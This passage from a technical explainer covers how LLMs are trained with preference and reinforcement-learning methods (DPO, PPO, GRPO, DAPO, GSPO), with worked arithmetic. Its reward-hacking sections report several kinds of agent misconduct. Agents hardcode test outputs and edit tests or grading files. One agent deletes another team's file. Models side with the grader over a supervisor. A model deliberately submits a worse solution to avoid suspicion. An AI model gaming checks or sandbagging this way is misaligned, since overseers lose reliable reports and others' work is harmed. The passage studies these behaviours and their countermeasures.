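where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Suppose β is 0.1. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer from −20 to −18 and lowers that of the rejected one from −21 to −24. The changes are +2 and −3, a gap of 5, which β scales to 0.5. The predicted preference rises from 50% to 62%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47.

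The loss would be just as low if the preferred answer had fallen to −22 and the rejected one to −28. DPO can therefore make both answers less likely, so teams should track the probability of the preferred answer as well as the loss.

DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning because it needs no new rollouts during training, but it can only learn from a fixed set of answer pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts, using their verifiers to label the pairs for DPO. Starting from the same instruction-tuned model, reinforcement learning scored 85.8 on IFEval against DPO's 76.9, and 28.6 on IFBench against 25.2. Good pairs were also hard to find, since even the best of the five models that wrote the answers met every constraint only 26% of the time.

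### Rubrics and models that judge themselves

A rubric splits an overall judgment into criteria that a judge, usually a language model, can apply one at a time. Suppose a rubric for advice about a withheld rental deposit gives 3 points for naming the legal deadline, 2 for suggesting a written request and 1 for being brief. An answer that misses only the written request scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The judge can still get a criterion wrong, but developers can see which criteria earned points.

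Kimi K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic and uses rubrics to compare them in pairs. The core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. Two further rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. A response must not open with praise for the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. People write additional rubrics for particular kinds of request.

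Moonshot also keeps training the critic on rollouts from tasks with verifiers, expecting that training on objective results will improve its judgment on other tasks. That seems more plausible for factual errors than for tone. Kimi K2 ranked fifth on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard in July 2025, based on over 3,000 blind user votes. This suggests that users liked its answers, but it doesn't measure how much the critic contributed. Moonshot acknowledges that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics penalize hedging and favor a single clear answer.

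*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that relies even more on self-judging. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with a generative reward model, which reasons in writing about an answer and a rubric before giving a score. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

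There is a reasonable case for using the policy as its own judge. A fixed reward model has been trained on only certain kinds of answers, and the policy may soon write answers unlike any of them. When the policy is the judge, the judge changes along with the answers and can use the same reasoning ability to check a difficult one. A judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm, because DeepSeek's training algorithm compares rollouts of the same prompt with each other.

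Errors that the writer and the judge share are a bigger problem. If a model that grades its own answers has learned the wrong date for a historical event, it may write that date, mark it as correct and lower the scores of rollouts that gave the right one. Each update then reinforces the mistake. A separate judge also makes errors, but it is less likely to make the same ones.

DeepSeek gives no figures to support its claim, so it is hard to say how well the design limits this risk. People and an unrelated model could test it by scoring samples from the beginning and end of training. If only the model's scores of its own work went up, it would have learned to produce answers it scores highly, not better ones.

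### Passing the test without doing the task

Reward hacking in code often exploits the unit tests. A model asked for a sorting function and shown three tests can write code that stores the three expected outputs and returns whichever one matches the input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

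The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often models cheat. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range of cheating rates for the open-weight models.

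| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest cheating rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). However, the two highest rates belong to closed models, so keeping the weights private does not explain the low rates. Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also describe finished models, so they can't show which rewards produced the behavior.

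### Reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can exploit a faulty test without reward-seeking, because it can do so without knowing that it is being graded. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that tries to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

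*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) got around this by changing the model's beliefs. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

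The test used two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. A developer who tested the model only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have concluded that it had become more honest.

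The same pattern appeared with trivial preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader against users or developers more often as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also tested the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and its behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in versions that others had trained to cheat on tests.

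Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. Training reinforces a trick for one kind of test only on that kind of test, but a model that works out what the grader rewards can raise its scores in many environments. Varying the training tasks helped Pyatkin and colleagues' models follow new constraints, but it may not prevent reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores well on all of the tasks.

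### Signs and countermeasures

Teams can't detect these problems from the reward alone, because it rises whether or not the problems occur. Teams have to compare the reward with a measure that training doesn't optimize and read samples of the rollouts.

| Sign | Likely problem | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while human ratings or a second test stall | The policy is exploiting the scorer | Stop earlier, strengthen the KL penalty or add a second reward |
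| Answers get longer but no better | Length bias | Token budgets; preference pairs matched for length |
| Rejected rollouts contain correct answers | An overly strict verifier | Compare values instead of text; recheck a sample of rejections |
| Code contains the test inputs, edits the tests or reads grading files | Cheating on unit tests | Hidden tests, protected files and restricted internet access |
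| The model's scores of its own work rise faster than an outside judge's | Errors shared by writer and judge | Human-rated samples and an unrelated judge |

Some teams look for cheating directly. When training Kimi K2 to follow instructions, its developers added a check for responses that falsely claimed to have met a requirement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count of cheating reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

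Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts. The strictest warning cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. In a related technique, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to disobey. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy.

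A model's written reasoning can also reveal that it is gaming the grader, but doesn't always. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. Low scores don't guarantee honest work either. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Penalizing such reasoning is risky because the model may stop writing it down.

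## The reinforcement learning update, worked by hand

Once every rollout has a reward, the training program uses the rewards to update the model's weights. Developers of open-weight reasoning models mostly do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), and both build on the older idea of the policy gradient.

### The policy gradient

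The aim is to raise the expected reward J(θ), the average score the policy would get if it answered a prompt x an unlimited number of times. It is the sum, over every possible response y, of the response's probability times its reward:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(x, y)

There are far too many possible responses to add up. However, training needs only the gradient ∇J, the slope of J with respect to each weight. Only π_θ depends on the weights, and by a standard rule of calculus ∇π = π ∇log π, so

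∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

This is an average over rollouts drawn from the policy, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A step along the gradient therefore raises the log-probability of every token in a rollout in proportion to the rollout's reward.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this update reinforces correct rollouts and makes no change for incorrect ones. To use both, the trainer subtracts a baseline from each reward, usually the expected reward for that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. Tokens in above-average rollouts then become more likely and tokens in below-average rollouts less likely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the baseline does not change the average update. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so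 their slopes add up to 0 and the baseline's contribution cancels.

The baseline reduces noise. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong token and picks the right one 25% of the time. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the right token's raw score is 0.75 when the model samples the right token and −0.25 when it samples the wrong one. Without a baseline, a right sample contributes 0.75 and a wrong one contributes 0, for an average of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a right sample contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance drops from 0.105 to 0.047, so the trainer needs fewer than half as many samples for the same precision.

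All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so credit assignment is crude. If a model reasons correctly for 900 tokens and then makes an arithmetic error, the update makes the 900 good tokens less likely too. These misplaced penalties tend to average out only because the same good steps also appear in rollouts that succeed.

### PPO's ratio and clipping

Generating rollouts is expensive, so teams often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the rollouts no longer come from the current policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handled this with a probability ratio for each token:

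rₜ = π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π_old is the copy of the policy that wrote the rollout. A ratio of 1.3 means that the token is now 30% more likely than when the model sampled it. PPO multiplies the advantage Aₜ by this ratio, but limits how much the trainer can gain by moving the ratio away from 1:

min( rₜ Aₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

With ε = 0.2, the clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2. The table uses an advantage of +1.73 for a good rollout and −0.58 for a bad one.

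| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Smaller of the two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.73 | 1.3 | 2.25 | 2.08 | Clipped | No further push up |
| +1.73 | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.38 | Unclipped | Push up continues |
| −0.58 | 1.3 | −0.75 | −0.70 | Unclipped | Push down continues |
| −0.58 | 0.7 | −0.41 | −0.46 | Clipped | No further push down |

In the first row, the token has already become 30% more likely. The clipped value stays at 2.08 if the ratio rises further, so its gradient is zero and it no longer raises the token's probability. In the third row, a token from a bad rollout has become more likely, perhaps because of updates to other tokens. The minimum there is the unclipped value, so training can still lower the token's probability.

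Schulman and colleagues compared the alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39. The test supports limiting the updates, but the policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so it does not show that 0.2 is right for a language model.

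PPO also needs a baseline for every token, which it gets from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, objects that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The paper also says the value model is hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the model has to make a prediction at every one.

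### The full GRPO objective

GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Training maximizes

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( rᵢ,ₜ Aᵢ, clip(rᵢ,ₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢ,ₜ } ]

where

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Dᵢ,ₜ = ρᵢ,ₜ − log ρᵢ,ₜ − 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Average over prompts and over the groups of rollouts sampled for them |
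| G | Number of rollouts in a group |
| yᵢ and \|yᵢ\| | The i-th rollout and its length in tokens |
| rᵢ,ₜ | PPO's ratio for token t of rollout i |
| Rᵢ and Aᵢ | The rollout's reward and its advantage, which all its tokens share |
| ε | Clip range |
| ρᵢ,ₜ | The token's probability under the reference model, divided by its probability under the current policy |
| Dᵢ,ₜ | Estimate of the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model |
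| β | Weight of the KL term |

The reference model is normally the instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started. The formula for Dᵢ,ₜ requires only the probability of the token that the model sampled. In the earlier example, the model began with equal probabilities for two tokens and moved to 0.9 and 0.1. For the more likely token, ρ is 0.5/0.9 and D is 0.143. For the other, ρ is 5 and D is 2.391. The policy samples them 90% and 10% of the time, so the average D is 0.37, which equals the KL divergence calculated for that example.

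DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question, a β of 0.04 and one update per batch. With one update, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. This training, which used rewards from a reward model, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### One group of eight

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

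(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875

The standard deviation is the square root, 0.433. The advantages are therefore

- correct rollouts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- incorrect rollouts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The eight advantages add up to zero, since two rollouts at +1.73 balance six at −0.58. If the policy had solved the problem six times out of eight, each correct rollout would have had an advantage of only +0.58. A correct rollout therefore gets more weight in the update when the policy usually fails the problem.

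### Why difficulty matters

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) call these silent groups in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts is silent is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups of eight (0.95⁸) contain no correct rollout.

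Bay and Yearick also estimated the silent share for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each.

| Group size | Silent at 5% success | Silent at 50% success | Silent across Big-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 0.8% | 44% |
| 16 | 44% | under 0.01% | 32% |
| 32 | 19% | under 0.01% | 23% |
| 64 | 4% | under 0.01% | 17% |

By their count, 11.2% of the problems contribute nothing to the update at any group size, because the model solved them either always or never. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts.

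Choosing problems of suitable difficulty can help more than using larger groups. Suppose a team has enough compute for 64 rollouts. On problems with a 5% success rate, eight groups of eight give 2.7 useful groups on average, while four groups of 16 give 2.2. On problems with a 50% success rate, eight groups of eight give 7.9. It is therefore useful to filter prompts by difficulty before training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.

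Z.ai chose much harder problems for GLM-5. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai kept math and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could solve. It sampled 32 rollouts per problem, which helps when successes are rare. A filter like this goes out of date, because a problem with a 5% solve rate at the start may reach 95% during training and become nearly useless.

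### What Dr. GRPO changed

Liu and colleagues argued that two of GRPO's divisions distort the update, and removed both in a version they call Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

As in instruction tuning, dividing by length gives each token in a long rollout less weight. If two incorrect rollouts each have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 500 tokens long and the other 2,000, each token's share is −0.00116 in the short one and −0.00029 in the long one. The update therefore penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. Among correct answers, it reinforces each token more when the answer is short. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum allowed length.

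Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Growing responses are weak evidence that a model is learning to reason more deeply, since part of the growth can come from the loss function. Switching to PPO would not necessarily help, because Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in five popular open-source PPO implementations, although PPO's objective, as they write it, does not include it.

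Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the group of eight are simply the reward minus the mean:

- correct rollouts: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- incorrect rollouts: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The ratio between them is still 3 to 1, so the division doesn't change the direction of the update for this problem. It changes how much weight the problem gets compared with others. Bay and Yearick prove that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the first GRPO update on a group is the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of its correct and incorrect rollouts. Their proof leaves out the KL term and the division by length. Without the division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared.

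| Correct out of 8 | GRPO advantages (correct, incorrect) | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38, −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

GRPO gives the most weight to evenly split groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says it gives the most emphasis to nearly decided groups, such as a 7–1 split, but that is true only of the single odd rollout, whose advantage is 2.65, and not of the group as a whole. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of a 7–1 group from 44% to 66% of an even group's weight.

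Whether that is a flaw depends on the goal. Bay and Yearick show that, with large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on each problem. By GRPO's measure, raising a problem from 5% to 10% counts almost twice as much as raising one from 50% to 55%. A team that wants progress on its hardest problems might prefer GRPO.

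In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO reached a 99% success rate on the hardest quarter of problems, and Dr. GRPO reached 88%. But the simulation treated each problem as a separate one-parameter model, so practice on one problem could not help with another. Removing the division also cuts every multiplier at least in half, so Dr. GRPO's smaller steps may explain some of the difference.

Dr. GRPO's advantages match those of an older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), up to a constant factor. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. For a correct rollout in the group of eight, the other seven average 1/7, so the RLOO advantage is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, which is 8/7 of Dr. GRPO's 0.75.

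### DAPO's four changes

In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University first tried to reproduce the 47% that DeepSeek had reported on AIME 2024 for the base model Qwen2.5-32B, but reached only 30% with plain GRPO. The team closed the gap with four changes and published its code and data.

Its first change was to raise the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leave the lower one at 0.8. In the GRPO runs, the model soon gave nearly identical answers to some prompts, which left GRPO little to compare. The team blamed the upper limit, which restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1.08 before clipping took effect, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never affects it. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further increase from the update once it passes 0.012. The new limit raises that threshold to 0.0128, a small difference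 that compounds over successive batches. If this token rose exactly to the limit in each of ten batches, its probability would reach 0.062 under the old rule and 0.118 under the new one.

The team also introduced dynamic sampling, in which the trainer discards silent groups and keeps sampling until every group in the batch has both correct and incorrect rollouts. DAPO uses groups of 16, so a problem with a 5% success rate takes an average of 1.8 groups to produce one with mixed results. The extra sampling doesn't necessarily slow training much, because the time for a batch often depends on its few longest rollouts. In the team's comparison, training with dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner.

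DAPO addresses the length problem by averaging the loss over all tokens in a group instead of first averaging within each rollout. Each token in the 500-token and 2,000-token answers above would then count equally in the loss. The team had noticed that GRPO failed to suppress long rollouts full of gibberish and repetition.

The remaining change affects rollouts that hit the length limit. Scoring them as failures penalizes sound reasoning that was cut off. The team first left these rollouts out of the loss, then added a gradual penalty. A response of up to 16,384 tokens incurs no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly, reaching 1 point at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1.

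| Training, with each row adding to the one above | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leave out truncated rollouts | 36 |
| Higher upper clip limit | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Average over all tokens | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain, 8 points, but the team measured it with all the other changes in place. Adding the changes in a different order could have produced different gains. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces sampling noise but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The overall rise of 20 points is much more convincing than any of the small gains.

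### Which choices recent models keep

*DAPO* and Dr. GRPO both appeared in March 2025. Developers have since adopted individual changes from them but have not settled on one version of GRPO.

| Method or model | KL term | Clip range | Divides by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Yes | Same in both directions | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | No | Same in both directions | No |
| *DAPO* | No | Wider upward | Yes |
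| *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) | Yes, but weak or absent for math | Same in both directions | No |
| *GLM-5* | No | Wider upward | Yes |
| *Aryabhata 2* (2026) | No | Wider upward | No |

GLM-5 uses the same clip limits as DAPO, but they probably matter little there. Z.ai describes the training as entirely on-policy, so the current policy generates the rollouts for each update and the ratios should stay close to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 still divide by the length of each rollout, despite Liu and colleagues' criticism. DeepSeek also included a length penalty in the reward for reasoning tasks, which may offset some of the bias. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek again trained its specialist models with GRPO, using settings close to those in its earlier work.

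Developers give several reasons for dropping the KL term. Liu and colleagues argue that it was needed to keep the policy near text that a reward model can score accurately, and that a verifier's accuracy isn't limited in this way. The DAPO team expects long reasoning to take the policy far from its starting point anyway. Z.ai wanted faster improvement. The developers of Aryabhata 2, a model for science and math problems, could not fit a reference model into the memory of their two GPUs. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that the term often hurts training on code and math.

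Some evidence also supports keeping the KL penalty. In small experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end, and errors increased as training went on. But those models had no pretraining, and the penalty kept the policy close to its own recent rollouts rather than to a fixed starting model. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the risk of reusing rollouts many times than of the need for a reference model.

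DeepSeek kept the KL term for V3.2 but changed how it estimates the divergence. Suppose the reference model gives a token 100 times the probability that the current policy does. With the original formula, the KL term pulls the token's log-probability back up with a weight of 99, and the weight has no upper bound. DeepSeek multiplies Dᵢ,ₜ by PPO's ratio, which reduces the weight to log 100, or 4.6, when the ratio is 1. DeepSeek also varies β by subject, and found that a weak KL penalty, or none, can improve performance in math.

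Varying the KL penalty by subject makes sense because Liu and colleagues' argument for dropping it holds only where the verifier is reliable. If a model learns to exploit a flaw in the verifier, only the penalty keeps it near its earlier, more sensible answers. The argument is therefore strongest for math with well-checked answers and weakest for tasks that a judging model scores.

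## Keeping a large training run stable

A large reinforcement learning run repeats the GRPO update thousands of times and usually splits the work between two groups of chips. Most of the chips run an inference engine, software built to generate text quickly, which writes the rollouts. The rest run a training engine, which computes the updates and sends new weights back to the inference engine. Microsoft's largest job used 4,864 chips, 4,096 of them for rollouts, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report on Microsoft AI's first in-house reasoning model. The report's abstract and introduction don't mention a release of weights, so the model may not be open-weight, but the report is still useful here because it describes failed runs as well as the final recipe.

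At this scale, copies of the inference engine regularly crash, hang or slow down. Microsoft's software restarts them and sends their unfinished requests to other copies. Faults in the learning itself are harder to catch because they can damage the weights many steps before the scores drop.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is the sum of −p × log p over those tokens, where p is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split gives 0.33 and a 99–1 split gives 0.06. In entropy collapse, average entropy falls toward zero and the model stops sampling alternatives. This happened in the DAPO team's GRPO runs.

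The team's remedy was a higher upper clip limit, but a fixed limit is hard to choose. Microsoft AI found that entropy collapsed when the limit was too low and exploded when it was too high. Its software therefore adjusts the limit after every step, keeping it between 2.5 and 5. It raises the limit by 0.25 if entropy is below a target of 0.3, roughly the entropy of a 90–10 split, and lowers it by 0.25 if entropy is above the target. An older remedy, adding an entropy bonus to the loss, worked less well.

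A single rollout can also get stuck in a loop. The Chinese company MiniMax noticed that token probabilities rise sharply once this happens, so its software stops a rollout after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99 (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025).

MiniMax also saw the ends of long rollouts turn into garbled text. Incorrect rollouts were growing faster than correct ones and reaching the length limit first, so the last part of the text received mostly negative updates. MiniMax partly blamed averaging the loss over all tokens, which the DAPO team had adopted to suppress gibberish. MiniMax switched to a mixture of averaging by token and by rollout, and tightened its limits on update size.

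### Rollouts from an outdated policy

If the trainer waits for every rollout in a batch, many chips sit idle while the longest ones finish. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating rollouts and updating the policy at the same time, but the policy has then changed by the time a rollout reaches the trainer. Splitting one batch into several updates causes a similar mismatch, because the later updates use rollouts generated before the first update.

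*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares two asynchronous designs. In one, the generators complete a batch with the weights they started with, while in the other, PipelineRL, they load new weights in the middle of a rollout and keep generating. Both reached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL used less compute to get there because fewer chips sat idle. It worked best when the trainer could get at most eight steps ahead of the generators.

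Microsoft AI sends out new weights every five gradient steps and discards any rollout more than eight updates (40 gradient steps) old. The longest rollouts are the most outdated and tend to come from the hardest problems, so a strict age limit would remove the problems a team most wants to train on. Microsoft also lowered the learning rate by 10% when it allowed longer rollouts.

Outdated rollouts can show up in the logs as sudden spikes in the gradient norm, the overall size of an update. PPO doesn't clip the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one when the token comes from a bad rollout and has become more likely. With an advantage of −0.58 and a ratio of 200, that token's weight is −116, enough to outweigh thousands of ordinary tokens. Microsoft therefore drops tokens whose ratio exceeds 50.

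### Two programs, two probabilities

The inference and training engines give slightly different probabilities even when their weights are identical. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. The two engines add in different orders, and an inference engine may change its order when the batch size changes.

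Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate this mismatch from the effect of outdated rollouts by splitting the probability ratio in two:

π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

Here μ is the probability from the inference engine and π is the probability from the training engine. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training engine gives it 0.48 with the same weights, and the current policy gives it 0.60. The mismatch is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, the change in policy is 0.60/0.48 = 1.25, and the full ratio is their product, 1.2. A team that logs the two factors separately can tell whether a problem comes from the mismatch between engines or from the change in policy.

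Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested the mismatch on a 30-billion-parameter model, using 8-bit numbers for inference and 16-bit numbers for training to make the mismatch large. When the ratio did not account for the mismatch, training soon collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. Falling entropy can therefore be a symptom of mismatch, in which case raising the clip limit would not fix the cause.

The best remedy is to shrink the gap between the two engines' probabilities. In MiniMax's run, the gap kept the reward from rising. MiniMax traced most of it to the output layer, and computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities to about 0.99. Microsoft AI uses 16-bit numbers in both engines because lower precision gave larger gaps.

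Sampling settings can create a mismatch too. Microsoft samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 97% of the probability, which raises the probability of each remaining token by up to 3%. If the training engine ignores this cutoff, the probability of every sampled token is off in the same direction. Microsoft found that training on the excluded tokens could make a run diverge within a few steps, so it records the cutoff and reapplies it in training.

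MiniMax traced another failure to the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, often 10⁻⁸. Most of MiniMax's gradients were below 10⁻¹⁴. For a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, a constant of 10⁻⁸ shrinks the step to about a millionth of its intended size, while 10⁻¹⁵ leaves 91% of it. MiniMax, Microsoft, and Khatri and colleagues all use 10⁻¹⁵.

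### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Small errors matter when they are mostly in the same direction, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If the training engine's log-probability is too high by 0.001 on every token, the errors add up to 10 over 10,000 tokens, so the ratio for the whole response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.1 and a ratio of about 1.1.

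Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, built their method, GSPO, around an average that avoids this explosion. They argue that the reward applies to a whole response, so the ratio and the clipping should too. In GRPO, each token has its own ratio, based on a single sample, which they say adds noise instead of correcting for the change in policy. GSPO gives the whole response y one ratio:

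s = (π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^(1/|y|)

The exponent turns the product into a per-token average, so the error in the example gives a ratio of e^0.001, or about 1.001, for a response of any length. GSPO then keeps or drops the whole response. Its clip range runs only from 0.9997 to 1.0004, but over 10,000 tokens an average ratio of 1.0004 means the response has become about 55 times more likely.

Averaging doesn't remove the error, however, and 1.001 is outside GSPO's clip range. If mismatch alone produced that ratio, GSPO would drop every correct response from the update and still train on the incorrect ones. Teams usually avoid this problem by recomputing the old probabilities with the training engine. Zheng, Liu and colleagues suggest that GSPO could skip this step, but skipping it would be safe only if any one-sided error stayed well below 0.0004 per token.

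*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that GSPO learned faster than GRPO, although it clipped about 100 times as many tokens, and takes this as evidence that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests instead that most of GSPO's benefit may come from the clipping. In its preliminary test, GSPO learned about equally well when the importance ratio was used only to decide which responses to clip and not to weight the update.

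The later study by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, which has the same lead author as GSPO, also defends token-level ratios. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ, the product of the ratios is close to 1 plus the sum of the δs when that sum is small. With δ = 0.001, the product over 100 tokens is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. Over 10,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000 and the approximation gives 11. So token-level training is sound when the two policies are close, which is a reason to fix the mismatch and limit the age of rollouts.

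### CISPO: limiting the weight and keeping the token

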